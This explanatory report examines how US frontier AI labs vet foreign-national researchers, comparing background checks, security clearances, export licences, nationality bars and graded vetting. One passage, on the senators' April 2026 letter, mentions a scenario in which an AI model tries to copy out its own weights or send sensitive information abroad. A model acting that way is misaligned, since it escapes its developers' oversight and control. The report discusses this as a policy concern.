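# Vetting foreign-national researchers at frontier AI labs, and why supporters of lab security disagree about it

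## What AI labs need to protect, and who wants it protected

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American labs recruit worldwide, and many of their researchers are citizens of other countries, especially China. These researchers work with things that foreign intelligence services would like to have, so members of Congress, security analysts and AI researchers have taken up personnel vetting, which means any check on a person's background, ties and conduct before or during access to something sensitive. Few of them think the labs are secure enough, but they disagree about whether the checks should depend on nationality. That question became a practical one in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including the company's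 own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

### What a spy would want

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, known as the model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because they are the product of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. Anyone who steals the file and has enough chips to run it gets a working model immediately, without that spending, and can train it further for their own purposes.

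Stolen weights give a thief one model, while the methods behind them also help to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. An insight may concern how to design a model before training, refine it afterwards, or run the finished product at lower cost. Together, such insights halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to getting nearly three times as much out of the same chips each year.

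Researchers at the labs told Harris and Harris, in interviews for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient. Harris and Harris give a hypothetical example in which a rival who stole such an idea could do for $1 billion what would otherwise cost $10 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. This limits who could profit directly from a theft, though other thieves might sell what they took.

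The last thing labs need to protect is access to their unreleased models, which they test and use internally. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that these models are the real target because they are the most advanced American AI. A spy who can put questions to such a model gets much of the benefit without copying anything. On the day in April 2026 that Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most serious of several recent lapses at the company.

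### Why an insider can take what a hacker cannot

An insider threat is the risk of theft, leaks or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. Insiders have a real but limited advantage over hackers in stealing model weights. The file is large, a lab can keep it on a few guarded servers, and even the second of the five security levels that RAND set out in 2024 rules out storing it on laptops. Dishonest employees still have to copy the file without being detected, which is difficult if the lab's monitoring works. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that, in his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the lab's servers undetected. He did not know whether the company had since fixed it.

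Methods are much harder to protect. They are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and some exist only in the heads of the people who worked them out. Hackers can steal the written part. In 2023, an intruder into OpenAI's internal messaging system reportedly came away with private information about its technology. Hackers can't reach what nobody wrote down, but an employee can pass it on without downloading anything. The lab researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed thought that some of the most valuable insights would fit into a ten-minute conversation between experts. Conversations are therefore a target too, which is why the FBI took seriously the recorder that an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid in a conference room, as Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

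Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways of stealing insights and asked 20 invited experts in AI and security about them. The experts consistently named human intelligence as the gravest category. It covers bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, and coaxing information out of people who do not realise they are giving it. The panel was small, and its ranking reflects judgements about what is feasible, not a count of actual thefts. Much of what worried the experts was carelessness, such as employees saying too much at a party or in a conference talk. Background checks do little to prevent that, regardless of the employee's nationality.

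RAND's main proposal is compartmentalisation, or splitting up knowledge so that employees see only what their work requires. At RAND's fourth security level, even an operative whom a foreign state has placed inside a lab should be able to reach only one area of research. This greatly hinders research, because AI researchers make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and the experts disagreed sharply over when the added security justified it.

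### Two camps, two reasons

The people who press hardest for better lab security fall roughly into two camps. China hawks want it mainly to keep AI from the Chinese government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is a prominent example. In April 2026 he and Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa sent identical letters to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They wrote that protecting AI from Chinese espionage is "of paramount importance". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* gives their reason, which is that Beijing works against American security and economic leadership through state-backed programmes, corporate infiltration and coercion. In August Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary about unreleased models. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased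 AI Models* (2026) presents that letter as an effort to protect American AI from foreign adversaries.

Safety advocates want security mainly to keep dangerous models from anyone who might misuse them or lose control of them. Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI systems. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he called for urgent action because highly capable and dangerous systems might be close. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to help with requests its developer trained it to refuse. On this view, it would be a disaster if a criminal gang got the weights or someone leaked them anonymously online, whether or not China was involved.

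The labels describe what people emphasize, and many hold both concerns. Harris and Harris want to stop the Chinese Communist Party from stealing advanced AI, and they also warn that the Americans building it may be unable to control it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, accepts the dangers of misuse and loss of control but considers a Chinese lead, perhaps gained through espionage, at least as important a concern.

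### From the 2024 warning to the present

Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' company, raised an early and often repeated alarm in March 2024, in a report commissioned by the State Department. The company had interviewed more than 200 people, including employees of the leading labs. Its central finding on security, quoted in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, was that many of the labs' own technical staff privately judged the defences inadequate against a sustained campaign by a sophisticated thief. That June the brothers told The Washington Times (2024) that lab employees took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. They also said that a security official at one lab had reasoned that nobody in China could have stolen its work, because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared in public rankings. The finding had weight because it came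 from insiders, but the report named neither the sources nor their labs, so outsiders could not check it. The State Department said that the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

That finding is now dated. In April 2025 Harris and Harris themselves wrote that most labs had improved "somewhat", though not enough to hold off a state. Later estimates use RAND's five security levels, which run from stopping amateurs (level one) to plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level five). In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart put most frontier labs between levels two and three, with a few perhaps starting on four, but said that no lab states its level publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places them at about level three. A lab at that level can probably stop criminal syndicates and an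 employee who acts alone. It probably cannot stop an intelligence service, and an employee recruited by one can draw on its resources.

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked theft through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, welcomes this as a first step and asks for more government oversight. Much of the theft in question is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anyone with a customer account can attempt this from abroad, so vetting employees would not prevent it.

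The two camps agree on many remedies, including stronger network defences, tighter limits on access to the weights, and prompt reporting when something goes missing. Ladish thinks a partnership between government and industry may be the best way forward. Banks and Grassley asked the companies how they would notify the government of a threat and what help they could use from Congress. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to organise such measures, from binding federal standards with inspections to voluntary cooperation. Even voluntary cooperation could give labs access to the government's penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses, and to its personnel vetting programmes.

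### The question that divides them

Supporters of lab security agree on the need for vetting. Arnold would require federal vetting and clearance for everyone who works on the riskiest models. They disagree about whether a researcher's nationality should determine what he or she may access. Positions range from a nationality bar, which excludes people from a job or a system because of their citizenship, to graded vetting, in which the depth of the check depends on the harm that a person's access could do, whatever the person's nationality. Alarm about China does not determine which position a person takes. Harris and Harris, who believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, still want the government to find ways to vet, clear and hire foreign researchers.

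The debate is hard to follow partly because "Chinese researchers" can mean three groups of people whom American law treats differently:

- **Chinese citizens on temporary visas.** They are foreign nationals in every sense, and their right to work in the United States depends on the visa.
- **Green-card holders born in China.** They are permanent residents, and most remain Chinese citizens. They count as foreign nationals, since they are not US citizens, but export-control law leaves them out of its narrower category of "foreign persons".
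- **US citizens of Chinese descent.** Some were born in the United States and others naturalised. They are not foreign nationals at all, and a rule that singled them out would rest on ancestry.

Participants in the debate switch between different groups of employees, often within a few lines. In their letters, the senators asked each company how many "PRC nationals" it employed and how many of them had privileged access to weights. The opening sentence of Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) calls them employees "with ties to China". The two phrases describe different groups. An engineer with a green card who left Shanghai twenty years ago and has no family there is a PRC national, while a colleague born in California whose grandparents live in Shanghai has ties to China but is a US citizen.

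Harris and Harris conflate the groups in a more consequential way. They first discuss the share of lab employees who are Chinese nationals, for which their evidence is one unnamed senior researcher's remark that it is "pretty high". Citing former defence and intelligence officers, they then assert that China's Ministry of State Security selects its targets by ethnicity more than by citizenship. Finally, they describe pressure applied through relatives and property in mainland China, which they say affects some US citizens too. Each claim would require a different rule. The first would require a check on citizenship, the second a check on ancestry, and the third questions about family and money that a lab could ask any employee.

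## Background checks, clearances, export licences and bans: what each does and whom it reaches

Proposals for vetting lab staff rely on five measures: an employer's background check, a government security clearance, a deemed-export licence, a nationality bar and graded vetting. These measures, often all called "vetting", rest on different rules and stop different employees. A Chinese researcher with a green card, for instance, cannot get a clearance but needs no export licence.

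### An employer's background check

A background check is a company's inquiry into a job candidate's past, usually made through a commercial screening firm. After the candidate consents in writing, the firm confirms their identity, degrees and earlier jobs, searches court records for convictions, and reports to the company, which decides whether to hire. Citizenship matters only because the employer has to confirm that the candidate may work in the United States.

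A background check catches invented degrees and hidden convictions, but it is weak against espionage. If an intelligence service recruits a researcher with a real doctorate and an honest career, the researcher's CV contains nothing false. Screening firms cannot search the government's intelligence files, and they may struggle to confirm records kept abroad. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a far more thorough private check for frontier labs but still call private-sector vetting "inherently limited".

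### A security clearance

A security clearance is a government finding that a person may see classified information. This limits its use at a frontier lab, because most of what a lab wants to protect is company property that isn't classified. A lab cannot send its researchers for clearance just because their work is sensitive. Under the industrial security rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), no employee may see classified information until the government has found the company eligible. The company cannot apply on its own behalf and needs a sponsor, either a government contracting office or a company that is already eligible, according to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations.

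A clearance also requires US citizenship, so green card holders do not qualify, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles clearances for contractors.

A citizen applying for a clearance fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire that covers foreign activities, associates, financial interests and travel, among other topics. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. FEDCAS (2019), which advises applicants, notes that the form has questions about foreign ties but none about facts that might make them harmless, so applicants have to add those facts in the comment fields. People with close foreign ties also have trouble getting an interim clearance, which would let them start work early. Officials must first resolve the concern about those ties, and the evidence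 they need often comes from the investigation itself.

Trained officials known as adjudicators then decide the case. They apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), a set of thirteen guidelines in force since June 2017, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reproduces. The guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, debt, alcohol and misuse of computers. Adjudicators weigh everything they know about the person, good and bad, including how recent and how serious any problem was, rather than adding up points. They may approve the applicant only if access is "clearly consistent" with the country's interests, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which means refusing access.

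### How officials weigh foreign ties

Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers divided loyalty and possible pressure from a foreign government. Contact with a relative, friend or colleague in another country counts against an applicant only if it creates a heightened risk that someone could exploit, persuade or coerce the applicant, so having relatives abroad is not disqualifying by itself. Adjudicators also consider substantial property or business interests abroad, the people who share the applicant's home, unreported foreign associations, and unauthorised dealings with suspected foreign agents.

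Under SEAD-4, adjudicators may not discriminate by national origin, but they must consider whether the country where a foreign contact lives targets US citizens to obtain secrets. Parents in Shanghai therefore count against an applicant more than parents in Toronto. In principle, officials may consider where an applicant's obligations lie but not where the applicant comes from, though these are often the same place for someone who emigrated as an adult.

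The guideline lists six circumstances that can reduce the concern:

- The relationship, the country and the foreign contact's position make it unlikely that the applicant will ever have to choose between that person's interests and those of the United States.
- The applicant's sense of obligation abroad is minimal, or his or her ties in the United States are so deep and long-standing that officials can expect American interests to come first.
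- Contact is casual and rare.
- The contact is part of US government business or has an agency head's approval.
- The applicant has promptly reported contacts, requests and threats, as the agency requires.
- Any foreign property or business interest is too small or too routine to give anyone leverage.

A naturalised engineer might phone her retired parents in Chengdu every week and own a share of their flat. She could not call the contact casual, but she could show that her parents never worked for the state, that her share of the flat is worth little compared with her American savings, and that she has a husband, children and a house in California. An adjudicator might accept this, or might conclude that an intelligence service would exploit her affection for her parents. Because doubt counts against her, a refusal would be defensible even if approval seemed reasonable. Deliberately leaving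 the flat off her SF-86 would be a separate ground for refusal under the guideline on personal conduct.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns acts that suggest an applicant puts another country first. Examples include acquiring a foreign citizenship, failing to report a foreign passport, and taking a post in a foreign government or army. Dual citizenship does not disqualify a US citizen unless there is objective evidence of a conflict with US interests or of concealment. It helps if the applicant acquired the other citizenship by birth, exercised its rights only before becoming a US citizen, or is willing to give it up.

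An applicant can satisfy one guideline and fail the other. In February 2026, an administrative judge found nothing disqualifying under foreign preference but held that concerns about foreign influence remained (Foreman, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*). Another applicant, who had ties to Afghanistan, received a statement of reasons that raised foreign influence, answered it, asked for a hearing, and won access to sensitive information (Department of Defense, 2017). Two decisions are too few to show a success rate, but they do show that the outcome depends on individual facts and that applicants can contest the government's case.

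Non-citizens can get access to classified information only through a Limited Access Authorization, which lets them see particular information without holding a clearance. The Pentagon checklist on STIG Viewer (2025) reserves it for rare cases in which a non-citizen has an unusual skill that a defence project urgently needs, and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is available. The authorisation allows access up to Secret, the middle of the three classification levels. It covers a single programme or project and expires when that work ends.

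Before applying, the employer must obtain either a written decision to disclose the information or an export licence approved by the State Department. The official responsible for the contract must also endorse the application, and DCSA asks for an approved plan for controlling access. The researcher then fills in an SF-86 and goes through the investigation used for Top Secret clearances. A Chinese researcher would rarely get that far, because the State Department's policy is to refuse arms-export licences for Chinese nationals, and an official would be unlikely to approve disclosure instead.

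### A deemed-export licence and a technology control plan

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies this rule under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The legal definition in BIS's *Export* covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. Technology can be released without anyone transferring a file. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013, no way of disclosing design know-how is more effective than working alongside someone in a laboratory.

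To find out whether it needs a licence for a particular employee, a company works through four questions:

1. Is the technology controlled? Published information and the results of fundamental research fall outside the regulations. Even for technology inside them, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains, a company needs a licence only where a further provision requires one.
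2. Is the employee a foreign person? BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. Refugees and people with asylum are also exempt.
3. Which country counts? Only the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. An engineer who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
4. Would sending the same technology to that country require a licence? If so, the company must apply for one, unless an exception covers the release.

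The export regulations do not restrict hiring. A lab may employ a Chinese citizen who has the right to work, but it may need a licence before giving that person access to some of its technology. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) describes the licensing process. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will spread further. They can attach conditions to an approval. The employee cannot work with the controlled technology while the application is pending. Nationals of some partner countries are exempt from this wait for certain technology, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals.

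AI models make the first question unusually hard to answer. Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's output can sometimes count as controlled technology even if the model itself is not controlled. For example, testing whether an unreleased model can help someone build a chemical weapon might release controlled information to the employee who runs the test. The government can also control a model directly, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

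A technology control plan is a company's written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management's commitment to compliance, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In most industries, the company records who opened which files. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI labs log employees' prompts and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contained.

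Defence contractors that handle classified work may need a plan with the same name but a different purpose. The industrial security rule in the eCFR requires one from certain contractors with foreign owners, and from others where the government thinks it appropriate. Measures include distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. These plans restrict all non-citizens, including green-card holders. Export law does not restrict green-card holders, so a plan for deemed exports need not cover them, but a lab that copied a defence contractor's plan unchanged would shut them out.

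The State Department runs a second, stricter regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for weapons and technical data about them. ITAR also excludes green-card holders from its definition of a foreign person, as Torres Law's *Guide to Foreign Person Deemed Export Licenses* notes. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The EAR considers only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The Canadian engineer from China is therefore only Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR.

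The State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. The 2012 edition of the regulation (govinfo, 2012) applies the policy to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and excludes them from nearly all of ITAR's exemptions. Khawam and Schnabel confirm that the policy still holds for Chinese nationals. Because a lab cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain ITAR data, they expect labs to keep some employees away from work that deliberately draws out weapons-related answers, but they consider it unnecessary to bar those employees from using the models altogether.

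### The test of "substantive contacts"

ITAR also contains a test that considers an employee's foreign ties as well as nationality. Section 126.18, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, applies to foreign companies and governments that receive American defence equipment or data and employ people of other nationalities. They can share it with those employees either by relying on a security clearance from the host government or by having the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screening for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. Such contacts include regular travel to the country, a home or salary there, business relationships, demonstrated allegiance, and recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals. The employer must keep its screening records for five years.

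Khawam and Schnabel offer this test as a model for AI labs. It can only be a model, because section 126.18 does not cover the staff of American companies in the United States. The test is attractive because nationality does not by itself prohibit access. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from China, or from several other countries, is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Under a literal reading, a weekly call to parents in Chengdu would be enough to create that presumption. A lab that adopted the test without saying how much family contact matters could exclude nearly as many Chinese researchers as a ban would.

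### A nationality bar, with or without waivers

A lab applies a nationality bar by checking each employee's passport or immigration papers and denying or revoking access for anyone in the excluded group. This needs no investigators and can take effect within hours. It also avoids the risk that vetting will sometimes clear a person it should have stopped. But a bar makes no use of anything else the lab knows about an employee, and it does not protect against a citizen who spies.

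A ban's reach depends on its wording. A ban on Chinese citizens does not affect Indians, Britons or Canadians. A ban on foreign nationals shuts out green-card holders, who would be unaffected by a ban on foreign persons. Accounts of the June 2026 order differ on this point. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to foreign nationals, and Khawam and Schnabel refer to foreign persons. It also matters whether the ban applies to a job or to a system, because researchers who lose access to one model may still be able to do other work at the lab.

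A waiver allows individuals to be admitted despite a bar. The clearance system already works this way: it excludes all non-citizens, then admits a few through Limited Access Authorizations. The main condition is that the employer needs the person's skills and no suitable citizen is available. A lab might often meet that condition, because some of its researchers know things that few other people know. Needing someone's skills does not show that the person is trustworthy, so the government also investigates. A bar with generous waivers therefore requires much the same staff and time as individual vetting, except that an employee stays out until someone approves an exception.

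Without waivers, the results can be arbitrary. A researcher who becomes a US citizen on a Friday may access a system on Monday that was closed to her on Thursday, even though her relatives, savings and friends haven't changed.

### Graded vetting

Khawam and Schnabel propose graded vetting, with three tiers matched to the harm that a person's access could do. Most employees would need only a check of their status and a search of the relevant lists. Labs would also review the substantive contacts of employees who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking abilities. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including an adapted version of SEAD-4, a detailed questionnaire and continued checks after they start work.

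Thiergart and colleagues set out a more demanding scheme for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with the labs' security staff and wants labs to be able to reach RAND's fifth security level by 2028 or 2029. Under its draft standard, a lab assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Employees at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's form, and the lab checks it against sources that a private company may lawfully use. At levels four and five, the lab also interviews the employee and the employee's referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level one, with the interval shortening at higher levels to 13 months at level five.

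Duties also increase with the level. Employees at levels one and two sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the lab monitors them. From level three, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From level four, they must give notice of travel, and level five adds restrictions that continue after they leave the lab. These duties come with the position, so a level-three employee from Ohio has to report foreign contacts just as a colleague from Beijing does.

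Both schemes assume that only a small group needs the most expensive checks, but the draft standard's own rules make that doubtful. It puts every terminal on the protected research network inside secure areas called Red Zones, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Only level-five employees may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including people at level four, must be accompanied throughout by a level-five colleague. A lab that did most of its research on that network would have to raise many researchers to level five or pay level-five staff to accompany them. These rules for buildings undo much of the saving expected from the graded levels, though the standard is a first draft and a later version may resolve this.

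Deeper checks also take longer, and labs compete for people who have other offers. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other controls. That shortens the wait but gives the new employee access before the lab knows the result. Graded vetting does not remove licensing delays. If a Chinese employee on a visa needs controlled technology, the lab still has to apply for a licence and wait, however well the person did in the lab's own checks.

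The hardest objection to private vetting is that labs lack information that only the government has. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop the operations of the most capable states, and they suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority. Classified contracts are the most established option, but they rely on the clearance system, which excludes non-citizens. A lab that used them for its most sensitive posts would replace graded vetting with a nationality bar for those posts.

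Sharing information avoids that problem. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies may help AI companies vet personnel. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could withhold sensitive counterintelligence and send the lab only a recommendation. This would also ease the conflict with California's rules on investigative reports, which entitle candidates to request a copy. But an employee who lost access because of a confidential recommendation might have no way to answer it, whereas a clearance applicant receives a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. Khawam and Schnabel do not estimate how many people the government would have to vet, or how long it would take.

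No one has settled how to check a foreign employee as thoroughly as an American one, and Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens among their open questions. An American investigator can usefully visit a candidate's former neighbours in Chicago but not in Beijing. The lab then has to decide how to treat the years it cannot check. If it adopts SEAD-4's rule that doubt counts against the applicant, it will turn away many Chinese candidates even if its scheme ignores nationality on paper. Otherwise, it accepts more uncertainty about them than about Americans.

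### One job, three employees

Suppose three engineers do the same job at one lab and differ only in legal status. Lin is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, Zhou is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and Chen is a naturalised US citizen from China. All three query unreleased models every day but cannot copy the weights. They each came to the United States for a doctorate twelve years ago, phone their retired parents in Chengdu every week and visit them each spring.

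| Measure | Lin (work visa) | Zhou (green card) | Chen (US citizen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's background check | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Security clearance | Not eligible; limited authorisation possible in theory | Not eligible; limited authorisation possible in theory | Eligible if the lab has classified work; officials weigh family ties |
| Deemed-export licence, EAR | Needed if the technology requires a licence for China | Not needed | Not needed |
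| Deemed-export licence, ITAR | Needed for weapons data; policy is to refuse | Not needed | Not needed |
| Bar on foreign nationals | Excluded unless a waiver applies | Excluded unless a waiver applies | Not affected |
| Bar on foreign persons | Excluded unless a waiver applies | Not affected | Not affected |
| Graded vetting | Check matches the job | Same check as Lin | Same check as Lin |

Zhou's position changes most from row to row. Her green card exempts her from both export regimes, so the lab may show her technology that it would need a licence to show Lin, who holds the same passport. But it does not help her get a clearance or avoid a bar on foreign nationals. A politician who promises to keep "Chinese nationals" away from advanced models and then relies on export controls would not affect Zhou's access.

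Chen passes every test of legal status. The clearance process is the only existing government measure in the table that would examine his calls, visits and parents' circumstances. He would go through it only if the lab took on classified work; otherwise, he would face only the employer's check. Lin and Zhou have the same ties, but the clearance system would normally reject them for their citizenship before anyone looked at those ties.

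Graded vetting treats the three engineers alike only if the lab also applies it to citizens. The SL5 standard would do so, because it sets the level of vetting by position. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign-person employees, and a lab that followed them narrowly might review Lin's contacts and skip Zhou's and Chen's. A lab that reviewed all three would find the same weekly calls and yearly visits. If it applied a literal version of the ITAR test, it would have to presume that all three were risks. To keep any of them, it would need to weigh those contacts as SEAD-4 adjudicators do, by asking who the parents are, what leverage anyone has over the parents, and how strong the engineer's own ties to the United States are.

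## What officials have proposed and ordered, and what labs already do

American politicians have proposed their most explicit bans on foreign nationals for the national laboratories, the seventeen research centres that the Department of Energy oversees. Officials have mostly asked private AI companies questions and offered them help. The exception is a June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing two of the company's models.

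### Proposed bans at the government's own laboratories

Thousands of Chinese scientists visit or work at the national laboratories, whose research includes nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Paul Dabbar, a former undersecretary for science at the Energy Department, recommended banning Chinese nationals by default and letting the department grant waivers, according to Han's *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears*. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has championed legislation for a default ban with waivers that would also cover citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In March 2025 he and Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access for nationals of adversary countries. Congress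 had already enacted a narrower ban in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which closes the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories to citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, subject to waivers.

In January 2026 Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to go further and keep Chinese nationals from "any national laboratory site, information, or technology", wording that leaves no room for waivers. They were worried about the Genesis Mission, a government programme to build an AI and supercomputing platform for scientific research. According to their letter, which MeriTalk reported, the department had approved 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to the laboratories in fiscal 2024.

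The senators also complained that the figure of 3,200 left out permanent residents, so that "hundreds, perhaps thousands" more Chinese citizens were probably working at the laboratories (The Washington Times, 2026). A ban that included permanent residents would shut out Zhou, the green-card holder among the imaginary engineers in the previous section, as well as Lin, who is on a work visa.

Cotton's group argued that vetting was inadequate because Chinese scientists were arriving faster than the department could check them, and the checks might miss links to the Communist Party. The group added that Beijing could pressure even scientists with no such links to hand over what they had learned. A shortage of investigators is a reason to hire more of them or to admit fewer visitors, regardless of nationality. The argument about pressure is harder to answer, because no check on a person's past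 can rule out future coercion. But a ban on Chinese citizens would miss the US citizens whom Beijing could pressure in the same way.

The senators overstated this argument when they wrote of Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP". MeriTalk quotes the FBI's position that "the adversary is not the Chinese people". It also cites a private intelligence report that found 162 Chinese nationals went to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. That is about five a year. Going home to an academic job is not evidence of theft, though they did take their expertise with them.

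Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again in June 2026 with newer figures, reported in IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). In fiscal 2025, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short-term visits, took up roughly 1,300 long-term research assignments and held about 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. One scientist could appear in several of these counts, so adding them together would not give the number of people involved.

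The two senators asked how the department accounted for China's National Intelligence Law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to help the intelligence services on request. They also asked whether it planned to limit Chinese participation in unclassified research. The same question arises at AI companies, where most of the valuable work is unclassified. The Energy Secretary can set rules on who enters the laboratories his department oversees, but no official has the same kind of control over who enters OpenAI's offices. A government that wanted a similar bar at a private lab would need another legal basis.

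### Nine questions for nine companies

Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to AI companies on 29 April 2026 to request information, but did not propose a rule. Besides the five companies already named, they wrote to Microsoft, Amazon and two younger labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The full text, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), contains nine questions and a deadline of 26 May.

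Only two of the nine questions concern employees' nationality. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and which roles, if any, it considers "so sensitive that PRC nationals are not permitted to hold them". They also asked which roles are the most sensitive overall and what screening and monitoring the company applies to them. A company could therefore describe a nationality bar, graded vetting or both in its reply.

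The senators' other questions would apply even to a lab with no foreign staff. They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many such people it has, and whether it believes it can protect its weights from Chinese thieves. They also asked whether a company would tell the government if one of its AI models tried to copy out its own weights or send sensitive information to China. The rest of the letter is about Chinese espionage, but this question describes a loss-of-control scenario of the kind that worries safety advocates.

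The answers might be hard to compare because the senators asked about "direct or indirect" access to weights and to "weight-adjacent assets" without defining either phrase. One company might count only the engineers who can copy the weights, while another might include everyone who can query an unreleased model. The second company would report many more Chinese nationals with access, even if its security were better.

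None of the nine companies appears to have published its answers, and each has reasons not to. A company might invite a discrimination complaint by listing jobs closed to Chinese nationals, or more questions from the senators by saying it had none.

### An abandoned bar and an offer of help with vetting

The technology publication The Information reported that some Trump administration officials had also suggested barring private labs' foreign employees from frontier models, according to Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI of 2 June 2026, which instead set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release.

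OpenAI was among the companies that objected to restrictions on foreign talent. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in June that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This account also comes from The Information, as cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the officials meant all foreigners or only some nationalities, and whether they would have allowed waivers.

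Within days of the executive order, President Trump offered to help the labs vet individuals. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. He suggested six kinds of help, including "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and strengthening the security of data centres. The 120 days ended in early October 2026.

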